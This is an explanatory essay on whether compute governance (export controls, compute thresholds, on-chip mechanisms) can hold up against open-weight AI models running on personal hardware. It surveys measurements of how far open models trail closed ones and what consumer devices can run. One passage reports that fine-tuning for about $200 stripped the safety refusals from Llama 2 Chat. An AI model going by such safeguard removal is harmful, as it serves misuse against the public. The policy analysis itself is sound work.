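# Whether hardware-based control of AI can hold up against open-weight models that run on personal devices

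## What hardware-based control is, and the argument that open weights defeat it

Hardware-based control of artificial intelligence is the attempt to govern AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Most of the literature calls it compute governance, where "compute" means either the computing work that goes into an AI model or the hardware that does it. A government might restrict who can buy advanced chips, monitor how their owners use them, or require a licence for the largest projects. The United States has used one form of compute governance since October 2022, when it barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations.

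An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Some are so large that only a data centre can run them, but others run on a desktop computer with one graphics card, where no regulator can see them. Critics argue that this defeats hardware-based control because, whatever a government does about data centres, personal computers will be able to run models with the same capability a little later.

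### Training, running and copying a model

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights. For a language model, the developer's computers have the network predict the next word in a passage of text, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text.

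Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They assume that the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia sold at the time, achieves about 30% of its maximum 990 trillion operations a second during training. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 would need about eleven weeks. The chips must also exchange results constantly over very fast links, because each one's adjustments depend on what the others have just computed, so developers usually put them all on one site. One cluster that Amazon's cloud division had announced by early 2024 held 20,000 H100s and would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

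Using the finished model, which is called inference, takes much less compute than training it. The user types something in, and the computer runs it through the weights, which no longer change, to produce an answer. Sastry and colleagues estimated that running one copy of a large model took perhaps a few dozen chips, and a small model can run on one. Inference as a whole consumes more compute than training (Amazon's cloud division put it at 90% of its workload) because companies serve millions of people at once, but someone who wants answers only for himself needs just one copy.

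Training a model produces a file. A model with 20 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, so it can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and shut out customers. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, so it gives up these controls. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI made its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in August 2025, when it put gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

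Whoever has the file can also change it. A model's refusals of dangerous requests depend on its weights, and a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, can undo them. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers needed $200 and one graphics processor to remove the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had put a good deal of effort into safety testing. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

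### The case for governing through chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to restrict once it has been published. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues start from the fact that chips, by contrast, are physical goods, and they base their case on four properties of compute.

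A large training cluster is *detectable*. It fills an industrial building, can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households, and is likely to be visible on satellite images, though a determined owner might hide one underground. Chips are *excludable*, because whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to anyone else. They are also *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count them and look up what each one can do, whereas nobody can measure a research team's talent so easily. Finally, they come from a *concentrated supply chain*. In early 2024, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on ASML, in the Netherlands, which was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Regulating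 a few firms can therefore affect nearly every serious buyer.

The same paper also applies these four tests to the finished model, which scores low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. The case for compute governance is therefore mainly about how models are made, as the paper acknowledges fairly openly.

They see three uses for control over compute. The first is *visibility*, or knowing who is building what. Governments could have cloud companies report very large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. The second is *allocation*, which means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. Governments could subsidise university researchers or defensive technologies, or even adjust the overall pace of progress. The third is *enforcement*, where the proposals are more speculative. Chips could be designed to link at full speed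 with only a limited number of others, or to need a licence that lapses unless a regulator renews it. A training run could also require cryptographic consent from several parties before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating harmful use rather than manufacture, as most product law does, will not be enough for AI, because a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody can reliably find all the copies. People can share the weights online, and thieves can steal the weights of a closed model. They conclude that a regulator has to act earlier, during training, when the hardware involved is large enough to observe. Critics of hardware-based control start from the same fact about copies and draw the opposite conclusion.

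In practice, hardware-based control consists of four measures, all of which *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses. Export controls stop chip makers from selling their most capable AI chips to buyers in certain countries. Compute thresholds impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or the 10^26 in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. Customer checks would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute and report them to the government. On-chip mechanisms, such as the FlexHEG design described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), would put a tamper-proof processor beside the chip to verify or limit how the owner uses the chip.

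### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of these measures often have nuclear safeguards in mind, and Sastry and colleagues develop the comparison in an appendix. Miners dig up uranium ore, and processors turn it into yellowcake and enrich it to a low grade for power stations or a high grade for bombs. Chip makers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both chains are slow and expensive and pass through large facilities that inspectors can visit. States have tracked nuclear material for decades with serial numbers, export licences and international inspections, and few countries have acquired the bomb. The chip trade may even be easier to supervise, because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

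The analogy is loose in places, as the authors admit. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, and it emits no radiation for a customs officer to detect.

The more serious problem is that published weights are a finished product. A person with moderate skill in machine learning can download them and skip the expensive training stage, and accounting for chips will not show that this has happened. A leaked bomb design, by contrast, has seldom been enough to make a country a nuclear power, because the builder still needs fissile material, which inspectors guard. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that the release of weights "poses a significant threat to nonproliferation compute regimes". They took this as a reason for strong cybersecurity and for putting controls in place before capable weights are widely available. In January 2025 the Chinese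 company DeepSeek, working under American chip restrictions, published the weights of R1, which it claimed performed close to the leading closed systems.

### Limits that the proponents concede

The concession about uranium is one of several that Sastry and colleagues make. They also accept that any fixed level of capability becomes harder to govern through hardware over time, because each year better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach it and better chips make each operation cheaper. They reply that the frontier, the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date, also advances. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and other co-authors, makes this point by distinguishing relative from absolute capability. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the best model of the day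 will come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which a government can supervise. How reassuring this is depends on whether the danger lies in having the best model or in having one that is good enough to cause harm.

Some models need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at the task after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, at most about a hundredth of the number used for GPT-4. A specialised model of that size that could help its user design a pathogen would fall below any general compute threshold, so the 2023 US executive order set a separate and far lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Running such models takes even less compute. The authors say that compute governance cannot reliably control the hardware needed to run a few copies of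 a low-compute model, and that other policies will have to address the risk.

They also deliberately leave out consumer hardware. Monitoring it would intrude on ordinary people's privacy and give a great deal of power to whoever did the monitoring. The chips that matter for frontier training are data-centre AI chips, which they estimate made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. But they are not certain that consumer hardware can always be left out. In principle, someone could train a model on many linked gaming cards, though less efficiently, and if that became practical, governments would have to rely on other tools. Buyers under pressure could also get round the rules by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or using larger numbers of weaker ones.

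In their list of open questions, Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may influence when a capability spreads, to whom and for what purposes, but may not determine whether it spreads at all. Society would then have to use the delay to build defences. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues call it healthy to suspect such a paper of favouring AI developers, but a paper that concedes this much is not overselling compute policy.

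### The argument from open weights

The critics' case is usually scattered across remarks about downloads, cheap hardware and privacy. As a single argument it has five premises.

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Open-weight models reach any given level of capability months after closed models do.
3. Models at that level soon fit on personal devices, and the compute that a developer needs to train one keeps falling.
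4. Capability at that level is dangerous, however far the frontier has moved in the meantime.
5. There are too many personal devices for any government to control.

The conclusion is that controlling data centres delays harm and cannot prevent it.

Suppose a closed model acquires some dangerous ability today. Some months later an open-weight model can do the same, and later still so can a model that runs on a personal computer. From then on, the ability is beyond the reach of any rule about data centres, and by the first premise it stays there. Hardware controls might lengthen either delay, for instance by limiting the open developer's access to chips, but both delays still end. The second half of premise 3 covers the case in which today's developers all keep their weights private. If training an equivalent model takes less and less compute, a newcomer can eventually do it without reaching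 any regulatory threshold, and publish the weights.

In *Local AI Governance*, a review of the problem that models on personal computers pose for regulation, Sokhansanj (2025) says that such models lag the best closed ones by "just months". He observes that regulators cannot see a model on a private machine, and that finding out what people do with it would mean monitoring their computers, which he considers both impractical and a violation of their rights. He gives the example of a model that someone fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and put on Hugging Face. Hugging Face soon took it down, but it remained available elsewhere. Gomes similarly argues that no single country's restrictions are likely to contain a file this easy to copy.

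Premise 4 is often left unstated, but the argument fails without it. Sokhansanj gives an example. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hostile groups, some backed by states such as Russia and North Korea, had tried to use GPT-4 to find software vulnerabilities, deceive people and write code. By mid-2025, according to Sokhansanj, models that run on personal computers had surpassed the February 2024 version of GPT-4. The critic will say that if GPT-4 was worth keeping from those groups in 2024, an equally capable model is worth keeping from them now, and nobody can do so. A defender can answer that software makers have had better models for just as long and have used them to fix the vulnerabilities. Who is right depends on the kind of harm, since defences against hacking may improve along with the models in a way that defences against a new pathogen do not.

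Someone can accept most of the premises and still support hardware-based control. Gomes believes that open weights will spread and that restricting them drives users to places where nobody is watching, so he concludes that governments should move their controls into the chips that run the models. But he is thinking mainly of new data-centre chips, so premise 5 is still a problem for his proposal.

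The premises also differ in how far evidence can settle them. Premise 1 is a fact about digital files that both sides accept. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can test open and closed models on the same tasks to measure the time lag between them, check what fits in a graphics card's memory, and estimate how much compute a given score requires from one year to the next. The answers depend a good deal on which tasks they choose, and on whether "personal device" means a phone or an expensive desktop machine. Premise 4 is partly an empirical claim about what a model of a given level lets a malicious person do, and partly a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Premise 5 depends partly on the number of devices and partly on how much intrusion a free society should accept, which no measurement will settle.

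## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The second premise of the argument is that open-weight models reach a given level of capability months after closed models do. Several groups have measured the delay since 2025, and their estimates range from about six weeks to ten months. The estimates differ even for the same model, partly because the groups use different tests and partly because "months behind" can mean several things.

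### What it means to be months behind

The lag is the time from the day a closed model first reaches a test score to the day an open-weight model reaches the same score. On a graph of scores over time, with one line showing the best closed score so far and a lower line showing the best open-weight score so far, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. The vertical distance is the gap in score, which can be large even when the lag is short, because the best closed scores can rise a lot in a few months.

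yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures the lag on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In mid-June 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 51, a level that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model was by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. Someone who hears "3.4 months" might suppose that open and closed models were nearly level, and they were not.

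The 3.4 months is a backward-looking lag, the time since closed models were as capable as the best open-weight model is now. A government deciding whether to control chips would rather know the forward-looking lag, the time until anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one. Nobody can observe that yet. It will equal the backward-looking lag measured on the day an open-weight model reaches that level. If open and closed models improve at the same steady rate, the two lags are equal. If closed models have just made a large jump, the forward-looking lag is likely to be longer.

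In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag both backward and forward from Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Looking backward, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The forward estimate covers the time needed to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April. If Moonshot and Z.ai keep to their recent trends, they will match it in late December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after its launch, with a range for Z.ai of 6.6 to 12.5 months. These forecasts deserve little weight because they extrapolate from a handful of releases to a target score that is itself an estimate, but they illustrate how a jump at the frontier can nearly double the estimated lag.

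All the lags in this section are for the best open-weight model of any size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a gaming card. Models small enough for a personal device must trail closed models by at least as much.

### Epoch's estimates

The most careful measurements of general capability come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, including ones that only some of the models have taken. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A computer fits all of these at once, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the actual ones. The predicted score is

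1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale has no maximum, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, which is a drawback if that field is dangerous.

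In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long open-weight models had taken to match the scores of closed ones since January 2023. Averaged over every score that both had reached, the lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14, which is about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

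Epoch AI used a different procedure for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap in score averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so the analysts recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required its best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6. That was above GPT-5's 150.0 but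 below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. But its 90% interval ran from 148 to 159, so it could be tied with newer models.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open and closed models equals roughly seven months of progress. The lag in early 2026 was therefore probably six or seven months, while four months is closer to the minimum the data allow.

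It is also unclear whether the lag grew between the two estimates. The October figure is an average over almost three years, was calculated differently, and has a confidence interval that easily includes four months.

In November 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt the ECI on a Bayesian statistical model. According to its *Our latest work*, the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. It could also change the measured lag even if the AI models stayed the same, because with narrower uncertainty some open models now counted as tied with closed ones would be counted as behind. Epoch AI had published no new overall figure by early December, so its May figure of four months is still the latest. By then two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had moved to the top of the index.

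Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. This average is longer than the 3.5 months in the open-closed comparison, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Two things likely explain the difference. The Chinese-American comparison used a stricter rule, counting models as tied only if their scores were within one point, and for part of the period some of the best open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1-405B, were American. By 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons measured nearly the same thing, and American limits on chip sales to China now affect both gaps.

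### One model, five answers

Two governments have run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, compares open and closed models on hacking. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and allowed five attempts at each. A technical person with little security experience could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required ten years of experience. The institute also put the models into a simulated company network of about 20 computers and counted how many steps of a 32-step attack each model completed on its own. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

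*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics by a method similar to the ECI's. CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented data-centre chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model also has a score on the Artificial Analysis index, so there are five measurements of how far it trailed closed models.

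| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| All fields combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Still, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, also trailed further in the network than on the short tasks. It matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks, but in the network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5,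 which was seven months older and not the most capable closed model at hacking at the time.

The lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. AISI's internal tests had put open-weight models released between January and September 2025 at 6 to 10 months behind, compared with its July 2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a newer, less favourable figure of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a version of the ECI made up of cyber tests. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures do not establish that the lag grew again over the summer. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came between the models that GLM-5.2 matched and that summer's frontier, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict when open-weight models would repeat those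 jumps.

Open-weight models show similar delays in fields far from hacking. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that they trailed closed models by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on this test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so the delay covered most of the period in which that improvement happened.

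Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails closed models vary even more. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, a model seven weeks older, on 30 of them. It beat Claude Fable 5, which is five weeks older, on 12. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 puts K3 about a month and a half behind. On a provisional ECI, the lag is about five months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, 24 tested vision or carrying out tasks with tools. None tested hacking, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics, so the results are of little use to a regulator worried about weapons.

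### Which way the measurements err

Several biases make the lag look shorter than it is. The best documented arises when developers train a model on material resembling a well-known benchmark, which raises its score more than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't train on, and that its estimates may therefore understate the lag. Small models probably gain the most from such training, because it makes up for general ability they lack.

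In the American assessment, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on an unpublished test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 passed 75% of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench leaves more room for scores to differ, but that does not explain all of the wider gap. GPT-5.5's odds of passing a test case were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public benchmark and about five times GLM-5.2's on the private one. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Practice on public tests may account for only part of the difference, because PortBench is also a different and harder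 kind of task.

Closed developers also have models that nobody outside has tested. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty over hacking and weapons, and that their longer safety testing adds perhaps another month to the true lag. This extra time should count in a comparison of the developers' technical skill, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how soon after a capability goes on sale the public can download it.

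Other biases make the gap look larger than it is. The ECI covers only models with enough test results, which can exclude good open-weight ones. The October 2025 estimate had no score for gpt-oss-120b or the Chinese model MiniMax-M2, and Epoch AI noted that this probably made the current gap look larger than it was. DeepSeek V4-Pro had no score in the May 2026 data. Testers may also fail to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without instructions that Z.ai supplies, and AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models, which probably lowered their scores a little.

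Chance affects every test score, so it can make the measured lag too long or too short. The first closed model to reach a given score probably did so partly by luck, which makes the lag look longer because it is counted from too early a date. The first open-weight model to reach that score was probably lucky too, which makes the lag look shorter. If testers have tried many more closed models than open ones, closed models have had more chances to reach the score early by luck, and the measured lag will be somewhat too long.

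Tuning to the test looks like the largest of these errors, so the true lag in 2026 was probably six months or a little more for general capability, and longer for unfamiliar tasks or those with many steps. That still fits the premise that open-weight models trail by months. If Kimi K3's provisional score is about right, an open-weight model had by July 2026 passed the highest overall ECI score that closed models had reached by the end of 2025, though not their best result on every individual test. The premise is less secure for the levels that closed models have reached since then.

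### Why followers catch up

Followers can often see what pioneers have already found to work. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Researchers publish many of their methods, but even when a company keeps a method secret, competitors can see from the finished product that the approach is worth pursuing.

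Another route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek demonstrated this publicly when it released R1 alongside a much smaller model, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen 32B on R1's answers. Full distillation requires access to the stronger model itself, but a follower can get part of the benefit as an ordinary customer, by collecting a closed model's answers or having it grade the weaker model's attempts. This weakens hardware-based control because some of the expensive computing for the follower's model happens on the leader's chips.

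How much distillation contributes is unknown. Anthropic has several times reported tracing attempts to distil its models back to Chinese laboratories. The commentator scaling01 looked for an effect in scores on the Artificial Analysis index and found that Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025, and were still doing so in July 2026, despite having less compute and data. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could tuning to the index's tests or the comparison's focus on the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. scaling01 does not claim to have separated these causes.

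Followers also need skilled people, money and chips. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. But by July 2026, according to CAISI, investors valued it at about $65 billion, roughly ten times its value at its January listing in Hong Kong, and it was planning a second listing to raise more capital. A company in that position can hire people and pay for computing.

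A follower also needs less computing than the leader did. In the data behind its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, more than eleven times as much. The two models have ECI scores of 148 and 150. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and the Kimi figure would leave out any computing that other companies' models did to produce outputs Moonshot may have used. Even if the ratio is off by a factor of two, a follower can get close to an older frontier with a fraction of the original compute.

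### What could widen the gap

If distillation matters a lot, closed developers have some control over the lag. They can try to find and cut off customers who collect answers in bulk. They can also keep their best models for internal use or for a few trusted buyers, so that outsiders have nothing to copy. Withholding models loses sales, so companies are unlikely to do it for long unless a government or a serious accident pushes them to.

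The leaders would also benefit if the next advances came mainly from much larger models. Followers have kept up while training on relatively little compute, but a shortage of chips would then hurt them more. Mythos is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, and the commentator scaling01 expects other American companies to build models of a similar size. In scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot, so the gap would keep growing. But Anthropic's rate falls to 18 if Mythos Preview is excluded. These trends are also a poor basis for policy because another popular index, from Artificial Analysis, points the opposite way. The same exercise on that index has Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027.

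The lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open-weight family, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service, and Alibaba has done the same with some of its larger Qwen models. Muse Spark's ECI was 155.1, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the lag on that day would have been about two months, instead of the four to six that open-weight models averaged that spring. If more companies sold access instead of publishing, the lag would grow even if their technical progress did not slow. One well-funded company could also cut the lag sharply in a day by publishing its weights.

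## What a personal device can run

Hardly anyone owns a machine that can hold Kimi K3, although anyone may download it. Premise 3 is that models at a given level soon fit on personal devices, and the relevant models for testing it are much smaller than those at the top of the open-weight rankings. Whether a model runs on a personal device depends mainly on how much memory the device has and how fast the processor can read it.

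### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model normally needs all its weights in fast memory at once. The space they take up, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common format for published models, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB. That is twice the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090. At 4 bits it takes 16 GB, half the card's memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 1,400 GB for its weights even at 4 bits, enough to fill 44 of these cards.

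GLM-5.2 is smaller, with about 750 billion parameters, but it would still fill a dozen. Osman (2026) says in *The Desktop Frontier* that it runs on an Nvidia DGX Station, which fits under a desk, or on a server with eight workstation cards. Osman heads a company that helps people run models on their own hardware. These machines can be privately owned, but they are much more powerful than a gaming PC.

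A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they store numbers for each earlier token to avoid processing it again. In an August 2025 study of consumer graphics cards, Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for this store, enough for 8,000 tokens, and another 2 GB for the software. It also counted 0.54 bytes per parameter, because 4-bit files are slightly larger than the formula implies. On these assumptions, the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, can run a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and the RTX 5090 can run one of up to about 40 billion.

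Those limits are too high for long jobs. Epoch AI noted that some reasoning models were already writing 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the store to about 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

Newer designs have largely solved this problem. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that Meta built for devices with 32 GB of memory. Most of the model's layers look back over only the last 2,048 tokens, and the others store very little for each token. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the store for a 128,000-token session should take up only about 2 GB at 16 bits per number.

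### What quantisation costs

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Quantisation software typically divides the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. The rounding errors make the model slightly worse.

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when they run at lower numerical precision. They tested eight open-weight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on 10,000 questions from each of three reasoning tests. Each halving of the bits lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits, 52.0% at 8 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits.

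The 4-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 48.5% at the full 16 bits. It takes up 8 GB, while the 14-billion model at 4 bits takes up 7 GB. The paper concludes that size matters more than precision. These two scores are effectively tied, since the half-point difference is within the margin of error of a 10,000-question test, but someone short of memory still loses nothing by choosing the larger model at lower precision.

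### What limits the speed

To write one token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that the token uses. According to Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, a study of the widely used program llama.cpp, moving the weights often takes longer on a personal machine than the arithmetic does. That sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

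Apple's M4 Max chip has a memory bandwidth of 546 GB a second, which is how much data it can read from memory in that time. To run a 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, it has to read 16 GB for each token. It can therefore write at most 34 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

An iPhone 16 Pro reads only 60 GB a second, about a ninth of the M4 Max's bandwidth. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same 4-billion-parameter model on both devices at 4 bits. It took 3.5 seconds per question on the M4 Max and 37 on the phone, a roughly tenfold difference that is close to the gap in bandwidth. On the phone, quantising the model from 16 bits to 4 cut the time per question from 92 seconds to 37, because there was less data to read, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from 42.5% to 38%.

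A mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, reads only some of its weights for each token. Many of the weights are divided among small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them per token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads about 1.5 GB per token, which raises the M4 Max's ceiling to over 350 tokens a second. But the next token may need different experts, so all 35 billion parameters have to stay in memory, where they take up 17.5 GB.

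*JET* (2026) compared this model with Qwen3.5-27B on an RTX 4090. Qwen3.5-27B is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. On a general-knowledge test, the sparse model answered 4.2 questions a second with 82.6% accuracy, and the dense one answered 2.2 with 85.1% accuracy. The speed-up was far smaller than the ninefold difference in weights used, probably because the questions were multiple-choice. A model can process a question's tokens together, so the limit on writing speed hardly applies.

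Dense models make better use of limited memory than sparse ones. Before building Muse Glimmer, Meta trained series of dense and sparse models designed to fill the same 32 GB. The sparse models needed 2 to 2.5 times as much training compute to reach the same quality, so Meta chose a dense design.

One way around the speed ceiling is to draft several tokens ahead with a small helper network, which Meta also published for Muse Glimmer. The main model checks the whole draft in a single pass through its weights and keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects.

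### Phones, gaming cards and large desktops

In an ordinary gaming PC, the graphics card has its own fast memory, and only a model that fits there runs at full speed. A larger model can be stored partly in the PC's main memory, but it then runs much more slowly. Apple's recent computers can hold much larger models than a gaming card can, because all their processors share one pool of memory and most of it is available for weights.

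| Device | Memory | What fits at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | Models of around 4 billion parameters |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB | Up to about 27 billion parameters |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | Up to about 40 billion parameters |
| Computer with an M4 Max | 128 GB | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 60 GB |
| Largest shared-memory desktops | 512 GB | GLM-5.2, at about 375 GB |

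Developers design models for particular rows of this table. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes Google's Gemma 4 family, which came out in April 2026 in four sizes. The two smallest are for phones and similar devices, and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, is for gaming cards and workstations. A laptop can belong to almost any row, depending on how much memory it has.

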